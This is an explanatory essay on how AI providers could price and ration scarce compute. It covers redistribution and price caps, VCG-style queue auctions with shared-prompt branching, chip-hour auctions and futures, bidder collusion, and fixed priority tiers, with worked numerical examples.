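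We can learn more about people's financial need from their behaviour as sellers than as buyers. In Northwestern University's *When inequality is significant, free markets are not necessarily the way to go* (2020), Kominers gave the example of people who kept driving for ride-hailing firms early in the pandemic. Many of them probably needed the money badly, so raising their pay would have reached people in need. Cheaper rides, by contrast, mostly help wealthy people who ride often, according to a research summary from the Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago. For the same reason, cheaper tokens mostly help people who already buy a lot of them.

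The 2018 draft concluded that a planner who can make equal cash payments should never ration buyers, at least under certain regularity conditions, but that one who cannot may have to. In 2025, Kominers and Dworczak favoured offering a cheap, rationed option alongside a more expensive one without rationing.

The four-user example shows how such a menu works. The provider sells one guaranteed slot for $50 and offers the other in a draw whose winner pays $10. B buys the guaranteed slot, A and C enter the draw, and D stays out because D would gain nothing at $10. Revenue is $60, the same as in the sale at $30. If the provider keeps the money and a dollar to the provider counts the same as a dollar to a rich user, total benefit is 165, compared with 140 for the sale. If the provider shares the money equally among the users, total benefit is 255, compared with 230.

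The provider doesn't need to know that C is poor, only that some people in C's position are likely to enter the draw. If C would pay only $5, A would be the only entrant, and the menu would give A, who is rich, a discount and C nothing.

In *Redistributive Allocation Mechanisms*, Akbarpour, Dworczak and Kominers (2023) work out when a seller should depart from market prices. The seller can observe a label, such as whether a user is a student, but not how much each person needs money. Giving the good away or selling it cheaply can be justified when the label identifies a group in which everyone wants the good and a dollar is worth more, on average, than a dollar of revenue. It can also be justified when low willingness to pay within a group is a strong sign of hardship, but that condition is hard to meet.

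To serve someone who would pay r, a seller with a single price has to let everyone who would pay more have the lower price too. The value of serving this person is therefore

α(r − h) + Λh

where α is the worth of a dollar of revenue, Λ is the average worth of a dollar to people who would pay r or more, and h measures the concession to them. If all dollars are worth 1, this reduces to r and the highest bidders should win.

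Suppose instead that willingness to pay is spread evenly between $0 and $1. Suppose also that the worth of a dollar falls linearly from 2 for those who would pay nothing to 0 for those who would pay $1, and that the seller shares its revenue equally. Then h and Λ both equal 1 − r, and the formula gives r². This still rises with r, so the highest bidders should win, even though giving a dollar to the very highest bidder is worth nothing.

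Akbarpour and colleagues therefore expect market prices to be best in many, and perhaps most, settings. If one person would pay $10 for a cinema ticket and another $1, the difference probably reflects taste, but if one would pay $500,000 for a house and another $50,000, it probably reflects wealth as well. For people in rich countries, a $20 AI subscription looks more like the cinema ticket, but in a poor country it may be a large share of a month's wages.

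### Capping the price in a sudden shortage

Kominers and Dworczak define price gouging as a situation in which lowering the price from the clearing level would raise total welfare. A small cut does so when

S(λₛ − λ_b) + G(εₛ + ε_d)/p

is negative. S is the quantity sold, p is the price, and λₛ and λ_b are what a dollar is worth to the average seller and the average buyer. G is the buyers' total gain from their purchases, and εₛ and ε_d measure how strongly supply and demand respond to price.

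Suppose a provider sells a fixed 100 slots at $1 each, a dollar is worth 1 to the provider's owners and 1.5 to the average buyer, and the buyers' total gain is 80. Cutting the price by 1% moves $1 from the owners to the buyers, which adds 0.5. It also raises demand, so more of the slots go to people who value them less. If demand rises by 0.5%, this loses 0.5% of the buyers' gain, or 0.4, and the price cut helps. If demand rises by 1%, it loses 0.8, and the price cut does harm.

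A price cap is most defensible when neither supply nor demand responds much to price, sellers are rich and making large windfalls, and poor people need the good. AI meets some of these conditions during a short-term shortage, since providers can't add chips quickly. It is less clear how much demand responds to price, but the economist Ara Kharazian has observed that businesses can get a lot done with fairly cheap models, which suggests that buyers would switch if the best models became expensive. Kominers and Dworczak think price gouging is unlikely where affordable substitutes exist. They also note that cutting the price of hand sanitiser from $50 to $40 saves $10 for everyone rich enough to buy it anyway and does nothing for people who cannot afford $40.

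Their model assumes that everyone who wants to buy at the capped price has the same chance of getting to. In practice, rationing tends to favour people with more free time or better connections, and queues favour users who are more willing to wait.

### Why not leave redistribution to the tax system?

A government that wants to help poor people could tax incomes and let providers charge what they like. A theorem by Atkinson and Stiglitz supports this when people differ only in earning ability. *Optimal Redistribution via Income Taxation and Market Design* (Doligalski, Dworczak and colleagues, 2025) extends the theorem to people who also differ in tastes. Governments should leave the price of a good alone if taste for the good does not change what a dollar is worth to a person, society does not care more about people with one taste than another, and taste is unrelated to earning ability.

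These conditions can each fail for AI. A low-paid translator who needs a model for work may have to cut back on necessities to pay for it, so a dollar is worth more to that translator than to someone equally poor who has no use for AI. In such cases the best policy subsidises small purchases and taxes large ones. Copilot's credits do the opposite, since a subscriber who uses all of the $100 plan pays less per dollar's worth of tokens than one who uses all of the $10 plan.

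The last condition probably fails too, in a way that weakens the case for cheap tokens. If people who use AI heavily also tend to earn more, Doligalski and colleagues' results support taxing AI use. A general subsidy would then go mostly to the well paid. Unlike a government, a provider cannot adjust income taxes and can only choose its own prices and limits.

### What people consider fair

Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1986), in *Fairness as a Constraint on Profit Seeking*, found that consumers think it unfair for a seller to raise prices sharply when people suddenly need a product, unless the seller's costs have risen. For example, 82% of respondents said it was unfair for a hardware shop to raise the price of snow shovels from $15 to $20 the morning after a snowstorm. Most respondents ranked a queue as the fairest way for a football team to distribute scarce tickets and an auction as the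 least fair.

Later surveys had similar findings, according to Kominers and Dworczak. Elias and colleagues found that people opposed price surges somewhat less after thinking about the trade-offs of price controls. Holz and colleagues found that many participants would pay to report sellers who charged too much for masks and sanitiser during the pandemic, partly because they disliked the sellers' profits.

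These studies asked about shovels, masks and tickets, so they are only indirect evidence about tokens. They suggest that users would accept a price rise more readily if a provider could point to higher chip rents than if it charged more at busy hours. Fear of angering users may also help explain why providers prefer caps to peak prices, although Anthropic's and OpenAI's caps have drawn complaints too.

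A price rise isn't harmful just because people disapprove of it. The philosopher Matt Zwolinski argues that if prices can't rise after a disaster, people with less urgent needs may buy first and leave the most urgent needs unmet. Jeremy Snyder replied that high prices give the wealthiest the best access to essential supplies. Both effects are real, and which is larger depends on how closely bids reflect need rather than wealth, as in Weitzman's formula.

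### When the bidder is a firm

Firms buy much of the capacity that providers sell through their APIs, and a firm's bid has no welfare weight of its own. Akbarpour and colleagues conclude that a public body allocating resources to corporations should usually sell them, because it can do more good by using the revenue than by leaving the money with the companies. This argument applies to a private provider only if the provider's revenue also does some good.

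A firm's bid also reflects what its customers can pay. Suppose one app would resell the two slots to A and B, and another would resell them to C and D. The first could bid up to $140 for both slots and the second up to $40, so A and B would again get the slots, although neither company is poor. A tutoring service for low-income families would lose to an app for wealthy professionals in the same way.

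Giving the second app a cheap slot may not help its customers. If it has no competitors, it can still charge C $30, and C gains nothing. The app's owners gain $30, which is worth 30 if they are rich, whereas C would have gained 120 from a free slot. Customers would benefit only if the app faced competition or the provider required it to pass on the discount.

*IneQuality* (Bornstein and Peter, 2026) models companies that sell to both rich and poor customers and choose the quality of their products. It finds that companies with a lot of market power make their cheap versions worse so that richer customers won't switch to them. An AI company in that position might reserve scarce capacity on its best model for its premium plan and give everyone else a weaker model than the shortage requires.

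Some firms may also bid for reasons unrelated to the value of their service. Condorelli notes that spectrum auctions often favour new entrants because established companies bid extra to keep rivals out. A large AI company could do the same by buying up capacity that its competitors need. If such bids are common, the highest bidder may not be the firm whose customers would pay the most.

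## How would an auction for AI capacity work?

An auction for AI capacity could sell places in the queue for a model or hours on the chips themselves. Several companies already auction chip-hours, but the queue auction is still a research prototype. Harris, Prasad and colleagues (2026) worked out its rules in *Inference Auctions* and tested them on a single chip. In their design every waiting request eventually gets an answer, and the bids decide only the order.

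### Bidding for a place in the queue

When requests arrive faster than the chips can process them, the provider groups the waiting requests into a round and decides the order in which the chips read their prompts. For each request, the user states the most they would pay for it to go first instead of last. The auction assumes that this value falls in equal steps along the queue, so going ahead of 75% of the other requests is worth 75% of the full amount.

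Bidding a single number is simple, but it leaves out information such as deadlines. A user whose answer becomes useless after two minutes has to guess which place in the queue would be early enough.

Suppose A, B and C have each sent an unrelated request and would pay 9, 6 and 1 cents to go first. Going second is worth half as much to each of them, and going last is worth nothing. The provider serves them from highest bid to lowest, so A gets 9 cents of value and B gets 3, for a total of 12. Swapping A and B would reduce the total to 6 + 4.5 = 10.5 cents.

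Each sender then pays for the loss their bid causes the others, compared with bidding zero. If A had bid zero, B would have gone first and C second, for a value of 6 + 0.5 = 6.5. With A's real bid, B gets 3 and C gets nothing, so A pays 6.5 − 3 = 3.5. If B had bid zero, C would have moved up to the middle place and gained 0.5, so B pays 0.5. C pays nothing because their bid delays nobody.

| Request | Bid | Place | Value received | Payment | Gain to the sender |
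|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | First | 9 | 3.5 | 5.5 |
| B | 6 | Middle | 3 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| C | 1 | Last | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Economists call these VCG payments, after Vickrey, Clarke and Groves, who developed the idea. They reward honest bids because a sender's bid affects which place they get, but the price of that place depends only on what the others bid. B gains 2.5 cents by bidding an honest 6. If B bid 10 to get ahead of A, B would receive 6 cents of value but pay 5 for the 4.5 lost by A and the 0.5 lost by C, and so gain only 1. If B bid half a cent to save money, B would go last and gain nothing.

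The rule sets a bid to zero instead of removing the request, because a place in the queue is worth more when more requests are behind it. Without C's request, B would be last of two and get nothing, and the combined value to A and B would fall from 12 cents to 9. A rule that compared the queue with and without C would therefore make the provider pay C 3 cents for being last.

The provider collects 4 cents in this example. Harris and colleagues note that no other payment rule would raise more if it kept the same order, made honest bids optimal and never left a bidder worse off for taking part.

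In the earlier four-user example, most of the benefit to poorer users came from sharing out the revenue, so it matters what the provider does with the money. Sharing it within the same round would weaken the incentive to bid honestly. If each of the three senders got a third of the 4 cents, B could raise their bid from 6 to 8.9 and still be second, which would raise A's payment from 3.5 to 4.95 and B's share by about half a cent. The provider could avoid this by giving the money from one round to users in another, or by running rounds so large that each user has too little to gain from manipulating their share.

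### Requests that begin with the same text

Many prompts start with the same text. A company's chatbot puts identical instructions before every customer's question, and a coding agent resends the history of its work at each step. After the chips have processed this text once, they can keep the results in memory and reuse them for the next prompt that starts the same way. But memory is limited, and results from unrelated prompts soon replace the stored ones.

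SGLang, a program that many developers use to run open models, deals with this by arranging the waiting prompts in a tree that branches wherever their texts diverge. It finishes one branch before starting another. Harris and colleagues keep this system and use bids only to choose which branch goes first. At each fork, the provider first serves the branch with the highest average bid.

Suppose A bids 9, B bids 6 and C bids 1, and the prompts from A and C share an opening. A and C's average bid is 5, so B goes first, followed by A and then C. The total value is 6 + 4.5 = 10.5. The order A, B, C would be worth 12, but B's prompt might push the shared opening out of memory before C's turn. Serving A and C before B would also keep the opening in memory, but would be worth only 9.5.

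The average matters because moving one branch ahead of another delays every request in the other branch. Putting A and C first moves bids totaling 10 cents up one place, for a product of 10 × 1 = 10. Putting B first moves a bid of 6 cents up two places, for a product of 6 × 2 = 12. Comparing these products always gives the same answer as comparing average bids.

Keeping branches together never loses more than half of the total value. If an order keeps them together, so does its reverse. A request that gets 75% of its value in one order gets 25% in the other, so the values of the two orders add up to the sum of all the bids. The better order is therefore worth at least half of that sum, and no order can be worth more than the whole sum.

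So a request's place depends partly on who else uses the same opening. If B had bid 4 instead of 6, A and C would have gone first, and C would have got the middle place for free with a bid of 1.

Sharing an opening with low-value requests can also delay a valuable one, and its sender can avoid this by changing the prompt. When A shares an opening with C, A goes second, receives 4.5 cents of value, pays 0.5 and gains 4. If A's sender put a random word at the start of the prompt, the software would treat all three requests as unrelated. A would go first and gain 5.5, but the chips would have to process the old opening again for C. Harris and colleagues' proof that honest bidding is best assumes the prompts are fixed, so it does not rule this out. A provider could discourage the trick by sharing the savings from reuse among all the requests in a branch, including the first.

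### What the experiments found

Harris and colleagues tested the auction on one Nvidia H100 chip running an open model with 32 billion weights. They built queues of 1,024 requests from public test material, including questions about shared articles, the recorded steps of a coding agent, and branching lines of reasoning. They simulated the bids by drawing a value for each request at random, mostly from a distribution with a few very large values, and assuming that everyone would bid honestly.

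The table gives results for a queue of 1,024 requests, which the provider ordered in one round. Half the requests shared an opening with others.

| Order of service | Total value, order blind to bids = 100 | Prompt text reused from memory | Time to serve everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branches by average bid (the auction) | 112 | 60% | 319 seconds |
| Branches kept together, bids ignored | 100 | 59% | 322 seconds |
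| Bids alone | 141 | 23% | 615 seconds |
| Order of arrival | 96 | 21% | 629 seconds |

Across the different kinds of queue, the auction raised total value by 12% to 18.6% over an order that kept branches together but ignored bids, and speed barely changed. The gain reached about 100% when one group of requests with a shared opening had positive bids and the rest bid zero, which Harris and colleagues consider perhaps the most realistic case. But with rounds of only 32 requests, the gain on the queue in the table was about 1%. A small round contains few branches to reorder, so an auction adds little value unless the queue is long.

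The auction achieved about 80% of the value of serving requests by bid alone. But serving by bid alone made the chips process the same text repeatedly, and the average wait for the first token rose from 46 to 559 seconds for the longest branching prompts.

The measure of value understates this damage because it depends on a request's place in the queue, not on how many seconds its sender waits. If the chips worked at a steady pace, a request a quarter of the way down the queue in the table would start after about 80 seconds in the auction and about 154 seconds if the provider followed bids alone, but the measure gives both the same value.

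In one test, all the prompts fitted in memory at once, so every order was equally fast and keeping branches together lost 20% of the value with no gain in speed. A provider would want to check how much reuse its own traffic allows before adopting the rule.

Harris and colleagues did not compare the auction with fixed priority tiers. A provider that already charges double for priority captures some of the gain from serving urgent requests first, so replacing its tiers with an auction would probably add less than the full 12% to 18.6%. The gain in practice also depends on how differently users value capacity, which the researchers assumed rather than measured.

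The provider must also decide how many requests to collect before each round. In a test with four arrivals a second, more than the chip could handle, collecting 512 requests instead of 64 had little effect on the average wait, because the requests would have queued anyway. With one arrival a second, it raised the average wait from 45 to 328 seconds. A provider should therefore hold large rounds only when it is busy. Calculating the payments adds little delay, since the faster of two methods took 34 milliseconds for 1,024 requests.

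### Budgets and automatic bidding

A company that sends thousands of requests a day cannot think about each bid, and bidding honestly every time could use up its monthly budget in a week. Harris and colleagues designed a program that bids on a user's behalf. It divides the budget by the number of rounds to get a target for each, then bids

value / (1 + m)

where m starts at zero. After each round, m rises in proportion to any spending above the target, or falls in proportion to any shortfall, but never below zero.

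Suppose A faces the same rivals, B and C, in every round and has a target of 2 cents. With a step size of 0.1, paying 3.5 for first place raises m by 0.1 × 1.5 = 0.15. A's bid drops from 9 to 7.8, then to 6.9, 6.2 and 5.6. In the fifth round A falls behind B and pays only 0.5, so m falls and A's next bid rises to 6.2. From then on A alternates between first and second place and spends 2 cents a round on average.

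Harris and colleagues prove that the program's total shortfall, compared with the best bids in hindsight, grows with the square root of the number of rounds. Over 100 times as many rounds, the total shortfall is about ten times as large, so the shortfall per round falls to about a tenth. The proof assumes that the user's requests and the rival bids follow a stable pattern. But demand for AI changes a lot over a day, and a program that had raised its bids during a quiet night would overspend when the morning rush began.

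Automatic bidding can also let a less valuable request go first when one user has halved their bids to save money and another has not. In a simulation of 60 rounds, half the users had a budget equal to half of what honest bidding would have cost them. Total value was 9% lower than with honest bids when users had sets of questions with shared openings, and 7% lower when they ran coding agents. Harris and colleagues describe this as a loss of about 10%.

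A small budget is still useful because the program puts the user's most valuable requests first, but the program cannot make up for unequal incomes.

### Auctions for chip-hours

Providers that rent chips, and companies that run open models themselves, need machines more than they need places in a queue. Mithril's *Spot auction mechanics* describes a running auction for spare machines. Suppose Mithril has three machines to offer and receives six sealed bids of $23, $21, $16, $13, $12 and $8 an hour, each for one machine. The top three bidders win, and each pays $13 an hour, the highest losing bid.

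The auction runs continuously, and Mithril recalculates the winners and the price whenever it adds or removes machines or someone places or cancels a bid. If it removes one of the three machines, the $16 bidder gets a five-minute warning and then loses its machine, while the other two pay $16 from then on. If it adds two machines instead, five bidders win and the price falls to $8.

A company with several bids has a reason to misstate their value, unlike a bidder who wants only one machine. If the same company had placed the $23 and $13 bids, its losing $13 bid would set the price it pays, and withdrawing that bid would save it $1 an hour. Harris and colleagues' rule avoids this problem by setting all of a user's bids to zero together.

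Mithril also lets a customer make an all-or-nothing bid for several machines. It fills bids in order, starting with the highest price per machine, and skips any bid for more machines than are left. This can waste a lot of value. Suppose three machines are free, one customer offers $23 for one, another offers $22 each for all three, and two more offer $5 and $4 for one each. Mithril gives the machines to the customers offering $23, $5 and $4, who value them at $32 in total, although the customer who wanted all three values them at $66.

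Combinatorial auctions are designed for this problem. Participants bid on whole bundles, and a computer searches for the combination of bids with the highest total value. In July 2025, Auctionomics and OneChronos announced that they would use such auctions for chip capacity. Paul Milgrom, who shared the 2020 Nobel Prize in economics for work on auctions, co-founded Auctionomics, a market-design firm. OneChronos operates a trading system for American shares. The two firms' market would let buyers and sellers agree now on a price for future capacity.

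Salmon (2025), in *The AI Boom Needs a Market for Compute*, gives examples of preferences customers might include in their bids. A customer might insist on an uninterrupted stretch of time, or accept a break if someone else had an urgent need. It might prefer B200 chips but take more hours on older H100s for slightly less money. Salmon expects AI agents to turn plain-English requests like these into formal bids.

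An auction for AI capacity first needs a defined unit to sell. According to Upstarts Media's *The Startup And Nobel Prize Winner Building The First GPU Auction Market*, buyers tend to think in tokens, while sellers think in clusters of chips over periods of time. Milgrom declined to explain the standard unit the two companies had devised, and OneChronos would not name any business that had signed up. Salmon wrote in September 2025 that the companies were hinting at an imminent launch. In July 2026, Schwab Network's *OneChronos CEO on Compute as a Trading Asset & Regulation Process* described OneChronos as still going through the regulation process, so the plan has not yet produced evidence of how well such auctions work.

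Smaller sellers have gone ahead with simpler rules. Compute Exchange told Upstarts Media that it had held a GPU auction in 2025. Computable's *Buy and sell GPU hours for the exact weeks you need* (2026) advertised a sealed auction of H100 machines by the week, from August to January, with bids due by 31 July. Winners pay what they bid, unlike at Mithril. Among Mithril's six bidders, the one willing to pay $23 would want to offer just over $13 under this rule, but would have to guess that figure. A bidder who guesses too low can lose a machine to someone who values it less. Computable promised to publish every clearing price after the auction, which should help bidders guess better in later auctions.

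In 2009, Stokely and colleagues at Google described an experimental market in which the company's teams bid for long-term shares of processors, memory and disk space in particular clusters of machines. Google set higher starting prices where machines were busier. Some teams moved their work to emptier clusters, and others paid large premiums to avoid moving. Unequal incomes matter less in a market like this, because the company can set each team's budget.

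Auctions have not become the usual way to sell spare machines to outside customers. Amazon, the largest cloud company, stopped requiring bids for its spare machines in 2017.

### Price uncertainty

A company that builds a product on an AI model needs some idea of next month's costs. In an auction it never pays more than its bid, but it does not know how often it will win. Automatic bidding keeps spending near a target but lets the waiting time vary. Mithril's customers face a similar trade-off, since a low limit protects them from high prices but makes them more likely to lose their machines.

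Buying ahead removes more of the uncertainty. Computable's customers could buy January machine time in July at a fixed price, and could sell back hours they no longer wanted.

Futures contracts could protect a company against changes in rent without tying it to a particular seller. In August, CME Group (2026), which runs the largest American futures exchanges, announced plans for contracts on the rental prices of H100 and B200 chips, with trading to begin on 5 October. EconoTimes' *Hyperbolic CEO Proposes Market for Reselling Unused GPU Capacity* (2026) reported that regulators had extended their review to 9 November. Each contract would cover 730 chip-hours, or one chip for a month. A company that expects to rent an H100 in January could buy one contract at $3 an hour. If the average rent then rose to $4, the company would pay $730 more for the chip and receive $730 from the contract.

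The contract pays out money, not chips, so a company could be fully protected against the price and still find nothing to rent. Jasper Zhang, the head of the computing company Hyperbolic, notes that a company that has hedged its costs can be left paying for reserved machines it no longer needs, and he proposes a market for reselling them. Futures on chip rents would also do little for someone who buys tokens, since rents rose during 2026 while token prices fell.

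### The provider as seller

In an auction for places in the queue, the provider would own the chips, collect the bids and calculate the payments, so users would have to trust it. In the three-request example, A's payment depends on B's bid, which A cannot see. If the provider pretended that B had bid 8.9 instead of 6, it could charge A 4.95 instead of 3.5, and A would not notice. An outside auditor could check the bids, or the provider could publish them without names after each round. Charging winners their own bids would also solve the problem, since every bidder could check the bill, but it would remove the incentive to bid honestly.

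The provider also earns money from the queue. When A, B and C have to queue, they gain 8 cents in total after paying the provider 4 cents for priority. If the provider had enough chips to serve all three at once, they would gain 16 cents and the provider would earn nothing for priority. A provider without serious competitors might therefore prefer to buy fewer chips. Fixed priority tiers create the same incentive, because few customers pay double for priority when standard service is fast.

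Competition limits this, since users who wait too long can switch to another provider. The provider could also raise its ordinary token price once everyone gets quick service, recovering part of the 8 cents its users gain. Auction payments also help it decide when more chips are worth buying, because they show what people will pay to avoid a delay.

The provider also controls how long a model reasons before it answers, and usually charges for every token of that reasoning. *Test-Time Compute Games* (Artola Velasco, Rontogiannis and colleagues, 2026) proposes an auction in which providers compete for a user. In its example, each percentage point of accuracy is worth 2 cents to the user. One provider can reach 70% accuracy at a cost of $0.25 or 90% at $1, and its rival can reach 50% at $0.50 or 95% at $10. The first provider's cheap mode creates the most value, $1.40 − $0.25 = $1.15. But if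 both providers charge 25% above cost, the first earns more from its expensive mode, which still beats the rival but creates only $0.80 of value. In the proposed auction, each provider offers a quality and a price to an independent platform, which chooses the best offer and sets the payment so that the user does as well as they would have with the runner-up. The first provider now does best by offering its cheap mode. The user pays $0.90 and gains $0.50, slightly less than the $0.55 they gained with the 25% markup, so the whole improvement goes to the provider. Users did better in simulations with small open models that answered school maths problems. Their gain rose by 29% in a market of nine ordinary models and by 2.8% in a market of three reasoning models, under assumed profit margins and an assumed value of accuracy. Since August, Fluence (2026), a marketplace for chip rentals, has run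 similar auctions, in which sellers compete to supply a customer with a reserved cluster.

### Collusion

Bidders can also collude against the provider. Suppose A and B agree that B will bid 1.1 instead of 6. B still pays 0.5, but A's payment falls from 3.5 to 1.05, which cuts the provider's revenue from 4 cents to 1.55. B loses nothing, so A can secure the agreement with a small payment, and B has no reason to break it later. The most valuable requests still go first, so users lose only if the provider would have spent the money on more chips.

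A reseller could get the same result without any secret agreement. If A and B both buy through one company's account, the auction treats their requests as one user's and charges only for the harm to C, which is 1 cent. The reseller could charge A and B what they would have paid separately and keep 3 cents. This could happen in practice, because model routers already pass on requests for many customers.

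Harris and colleagues leave the design of a collusion-proof auction to future research, and Artola Velasco and colleagues warn that their auction may also be open to manipulation. Auctionomics and OneChronos promise tools to detect manipulation in their market. Large rounds would make secret agreements between strangers harder, because nobody would know whose requests would be waiting alongside theirs, but they would do little about resellers. A minimum charge for going early would protect some of the provider's revenue from both secret agreements and resellers. With a charge of 2 cents for first place and 1 for the middle place, for example, A and B would still take part and pay at least 3 cents between them, however they arranged their bids. If the provider set these charges too high, some urgent requests would wait behind less urgent ones.

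## How much is lost by selling a few fixed priority levels instead?

An auction ranks requests by bid, but users have to bid on every request and don't know the price in advance. A provider can avoid both problems by selling a few priority levels at fixed prices. The theory comes mainly from work on electricity, where a supplier that suddenly loses a power station has no time to ask customers what they would pay.

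Chao and Wilson (1987), in *Priority Service*, described a menu of electricity contracts with different prices and priorities. When power runs short, the supplier cuts off customers on the cheapest contracts first. Because customers choose their own contracts, the supplier learns who values service most without any bidding. Wilson (1989), in *Efficient and Competitive Rationing*, concluded that such contracts can achieve most of the gains of a spot market if customers' preferences are stable. Noussair and Porter, in *Allocating Priority with Auctions*, ran a laboratory experiment in which priority service allocated goods more efficiently than cutting everyone by the same proportion.

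### Two levels get three-quarters of the gain

Suppose many users each send one request. Each user values an answer at 0 to 100 cents more than the ordinary price, with every value equally common. Capacity is equally likely to be any share of demand, from none to all.

If the provider picks requests at random, each has on average a 50% chance of being answered. The average answer is worth 50 cents, so users get an average of 25 cents of value each.

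If the provider could rank users perfectly, a user who valued an answer at 80 cents would get one whenever capacity covered the top 20% of users, which happens 80% of the time. A user who valued it at 40 cents would get one 40% of the time. Multiplying each user's value by their chance of getting an answer and averaging over all users gives 33.3 cents, so perfect ordering can add at most 8.3 cents.

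If the provider sells two levels, the half of users with values above 50 cents buy priority. Half of the time, capacity covers less than half of demand, so priority users share it at random and on average half of them get an answer. The rest of the time, they all get one, which makes their overall chance 75%. Users at the lower level get nothing in the first case and have a 50% chance on average in the second, or 25% overall. The average value of an answer is 75 cents for priority users and 25 cents for the others, so the average value delivered per user is half of 75 × 0.75 plus half of 25 × 0.25, or 31.25 cents.

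With three equal priority levels, the chances of being served are 5/6, 1/2 and 1/6, and the average values are 83.3, 50 and 16.7 cents. Multiplying each chance by its average value and averaging the three products gives 32.4 cents.

| Equal levels | Average value per user, cents | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (random service) | 25.0 | 0% |
| 2 | 31.25 | 75% |
| 3 | 32.4 | 89% |
| 4 | 32.8 | 94% |
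| Unlimited (perfect ordering) | 33.3 | 100% |

With n levels, the provider captures 1 − 1/n² of the gain from perfect ordering. It loses value only when it serves a lower-value user ahead of a higher-value one in the same level, such as someone with a value of 55 ahead of someone with 95. Each level covers a range of values n times narrower than the full range, and its users' chances of being served under perfect ordering also span a range n times narrower. The loss is proportional to the product of the two ranges, so it shrinks by a factor of n².

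McAfee's *Coarse Matching* proves that two priority levels, divided at the average value, capture at least half of the possible gain under fairly standard conditions on how values and capacity vary. If values and chances of service both follow a bell curve, the two levels capture about 64% of it.

It also matters where the provider draws the line between levels. If capacity is equally likely to be anywhere from 80% to 100% of demand, which is a more realistic shortage for AI, two equal halves capture only 58% of the gain. Only the least valuable fifth of requests should ever go unserved, but a request worth 5 gets the same priority as one worth 45. Putting just that fifth in the lower level captures 92%. If capacity instead varies as in the original example but a few requests are worth far more than the rest, the top level should be small. Suppose that each time the value doubles, only about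 a third as many requests are worth at least that much. Giving priority to the top half then captures 59% of the gain, and giving it to the top fifth captures 77%.

The provider also has to keep some capacity spare for each level it adds. *Beyond Binary Priorities* (2026) simulated AI serving software with one to ten levels and found that four worked best, with no further benefit beyond five. The study measured speed and cost, not value to users, but it suggests a limit on the number of useful levels close to where the theoretical gains run out.

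### Setting the price of priority

The calculation assumes that users know what an answer is worth to them and choose the right level. In the two-level example, priority raises the chance of an answer from 25% to 75%, which is worth 25 cents to someone who values an answer at 50 cents. If the provider charges 25 cents in advance, everyone who values an answer at more than 50 cents buys priority and everyone below that declines. If it charges only for requests it answers, as AI providers do, the right premium is 33.3 cents, which also averages 25 cents per request because priority users get an answer 75% of the time.

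Chao and Wilson show that the right price for each level is the average spot price a customer would have paid for similar service. With unlimited levels, someone who values a request at 80 cents would pay 32 cents in advance. In a spot market, this person would buy whenever the price was below 80 cents, which is 80% of the time, and pay an average of 40 cents per purchase. That also averages 32 cents per request, counting the requests that weren't served.

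Users sort themselves this way only if an upgrade is worth more to those with more at stake. *Pricing Time, Not Just Tokens* (2026) makes a similar assumption about AI services that run on faster or slower chips. If the advantage of faster chips grows with how much a user values time, impatient users choose the faster levels whatever the prices.

A provider that sets the premium too low sells priority to too many people:

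| Price of priority, cents | Share of users who buy it | Chance of an answer with priority | Chance without | Average value per user, cents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 50% | 75% | 25% | 31.25 |
| 15 | 70% | 65% | 15% | 30.25 |
| 5 | 90% | 55% | 5% | 27.25 |

Priority would give no advantage if everyone bought it, and at 5 cents so many people buy it that they do hardly better than they would with no priority levels. The few who don't buy it almost never get an answer.

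Providers limit how much traffic gets priority. According to Google's *Priority inference*, a customer's default limit for priority requests is 0.3 times the standard limit, and Google handles any excess as standard requests. Microsoft's *Priority processing* says the company may move some priority requests to standard processing when demand for priority peaks. This protects the remaining priority users, but customers who paid for priority at busy times may lose it because demand is high. OpenAI, which renamed its priority level Fast mode in July 2026, may also downgrade requests from customers whose traffic grows too quickly, according to its *Fast mode*. OpenAI and Google charge the standard rate for downgraded requests.

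Wilson's condition about stable preferences matters less when customers can choose again often. API customers can pick a level for each request, so a firm can buy priority for a customer's question and use the cheap level for a nightly report. Monthly subscribers cannot do this unless the provider offers extra speed by the request. *Optimal Contract Period for Priority Service* describes contract length as a trade-off between transaction costs and efficiency, which depends on how well a customer's current needs predict later ones.

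### Splitting one level into two

Splitting a single priority level in two can leave every user worse off, even if it adds value overall. This table compares what each of four users gains on average from a request under random service and under two levels, where priority costs 25 cents, paid in advance.

| Value of an answer, cents | One level | Two levels, provider keeps the fees | Two levels, all users share the fees |
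|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 2.5 | 15 |
| 40 | 20 | 10 | 22.5 |
| 60 | 30 | 20 | 32.5 |
| 90 | 45 | 42.5 | 55 |

When the provider keeps the fees, a user who values an answer at 100 cents breaks even, and every other user loses. Priority raises a buyer's chance of an answer from 50% under the single level to 75%, which is worth only 22.5 cents to someone who values an answer at 90 cents. This user still pays the 25-cent fee because the chance without priority is now only 25%. Users whose values are near the middle of the range lose the most. Users lose 6.25 cents on average, and the provider gains 12.5 cents per user.

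*Gainers and Losers in Priority Services* (Gershkov and Winter, 2023) finds the same problem in a more general model. A monopolist can collect more from priority service than the service adds in value, and sometimes all its customers end up worse off. Competition doesn't necessarily solve this, since two rival firms may compete only weakly on the price of priority. Customers as a group can gain if priority service attracts people who would not otherwise buy. A discounted flex level, for example, might attract a researcher who can't afford standard prices.

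If the provider instead shares the fees equally, each user gets 12.5 cents back. Everyone then gains except the user with a value of exactly 50, who breaks even. Chao and Wilson reach the same result for priority service compared with random rationing. The provider can share the fees without sending out payments by charging 12.5 cents less than before for the lower level and 12.5 cents more for priority. AI providers that sell flex at half price and priority at double do something similar, but they also keep a standard level in between. A provider that adds only a priority level, without lowering any other price, is closer to one that keeps the fees.

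A poor user who could offer only 40 cents for an urgent request would now get an answer a quarter of the time instead of half the time. Sharing the fees compensates this user with money, but the answer may matter more to them.

### How reliable are flex and priority?

Users can choose well only if they know how likely each level is to answer their requests. In the two-level example, if users expect priority to answer 75% of requests and the lower level to answer 35%, only those who value an answer at more than 62.5 cents will pay 25 cents for priority. The average value then falls only slightly, from 31.25 to 30.9 cents. If they expect the lower level to answer 50%, nobody buys priority, and the whole gain from offering two levels disappears.

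AI providers publish little about how reliable each priority level is. Google describes the reliability of flex as "best-effort", with a target wait of 1 to 15 minutes, and that of priority as "high". Neither description includes a failure rate. In *Flex processing*, OpenAI warns that it may lack the capacity for a request, in which case the customer pays nothing and can retry at the standard price, but it gives no failure rate either. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of providers' rules, found no service guarantee for OpenAI's flex level.

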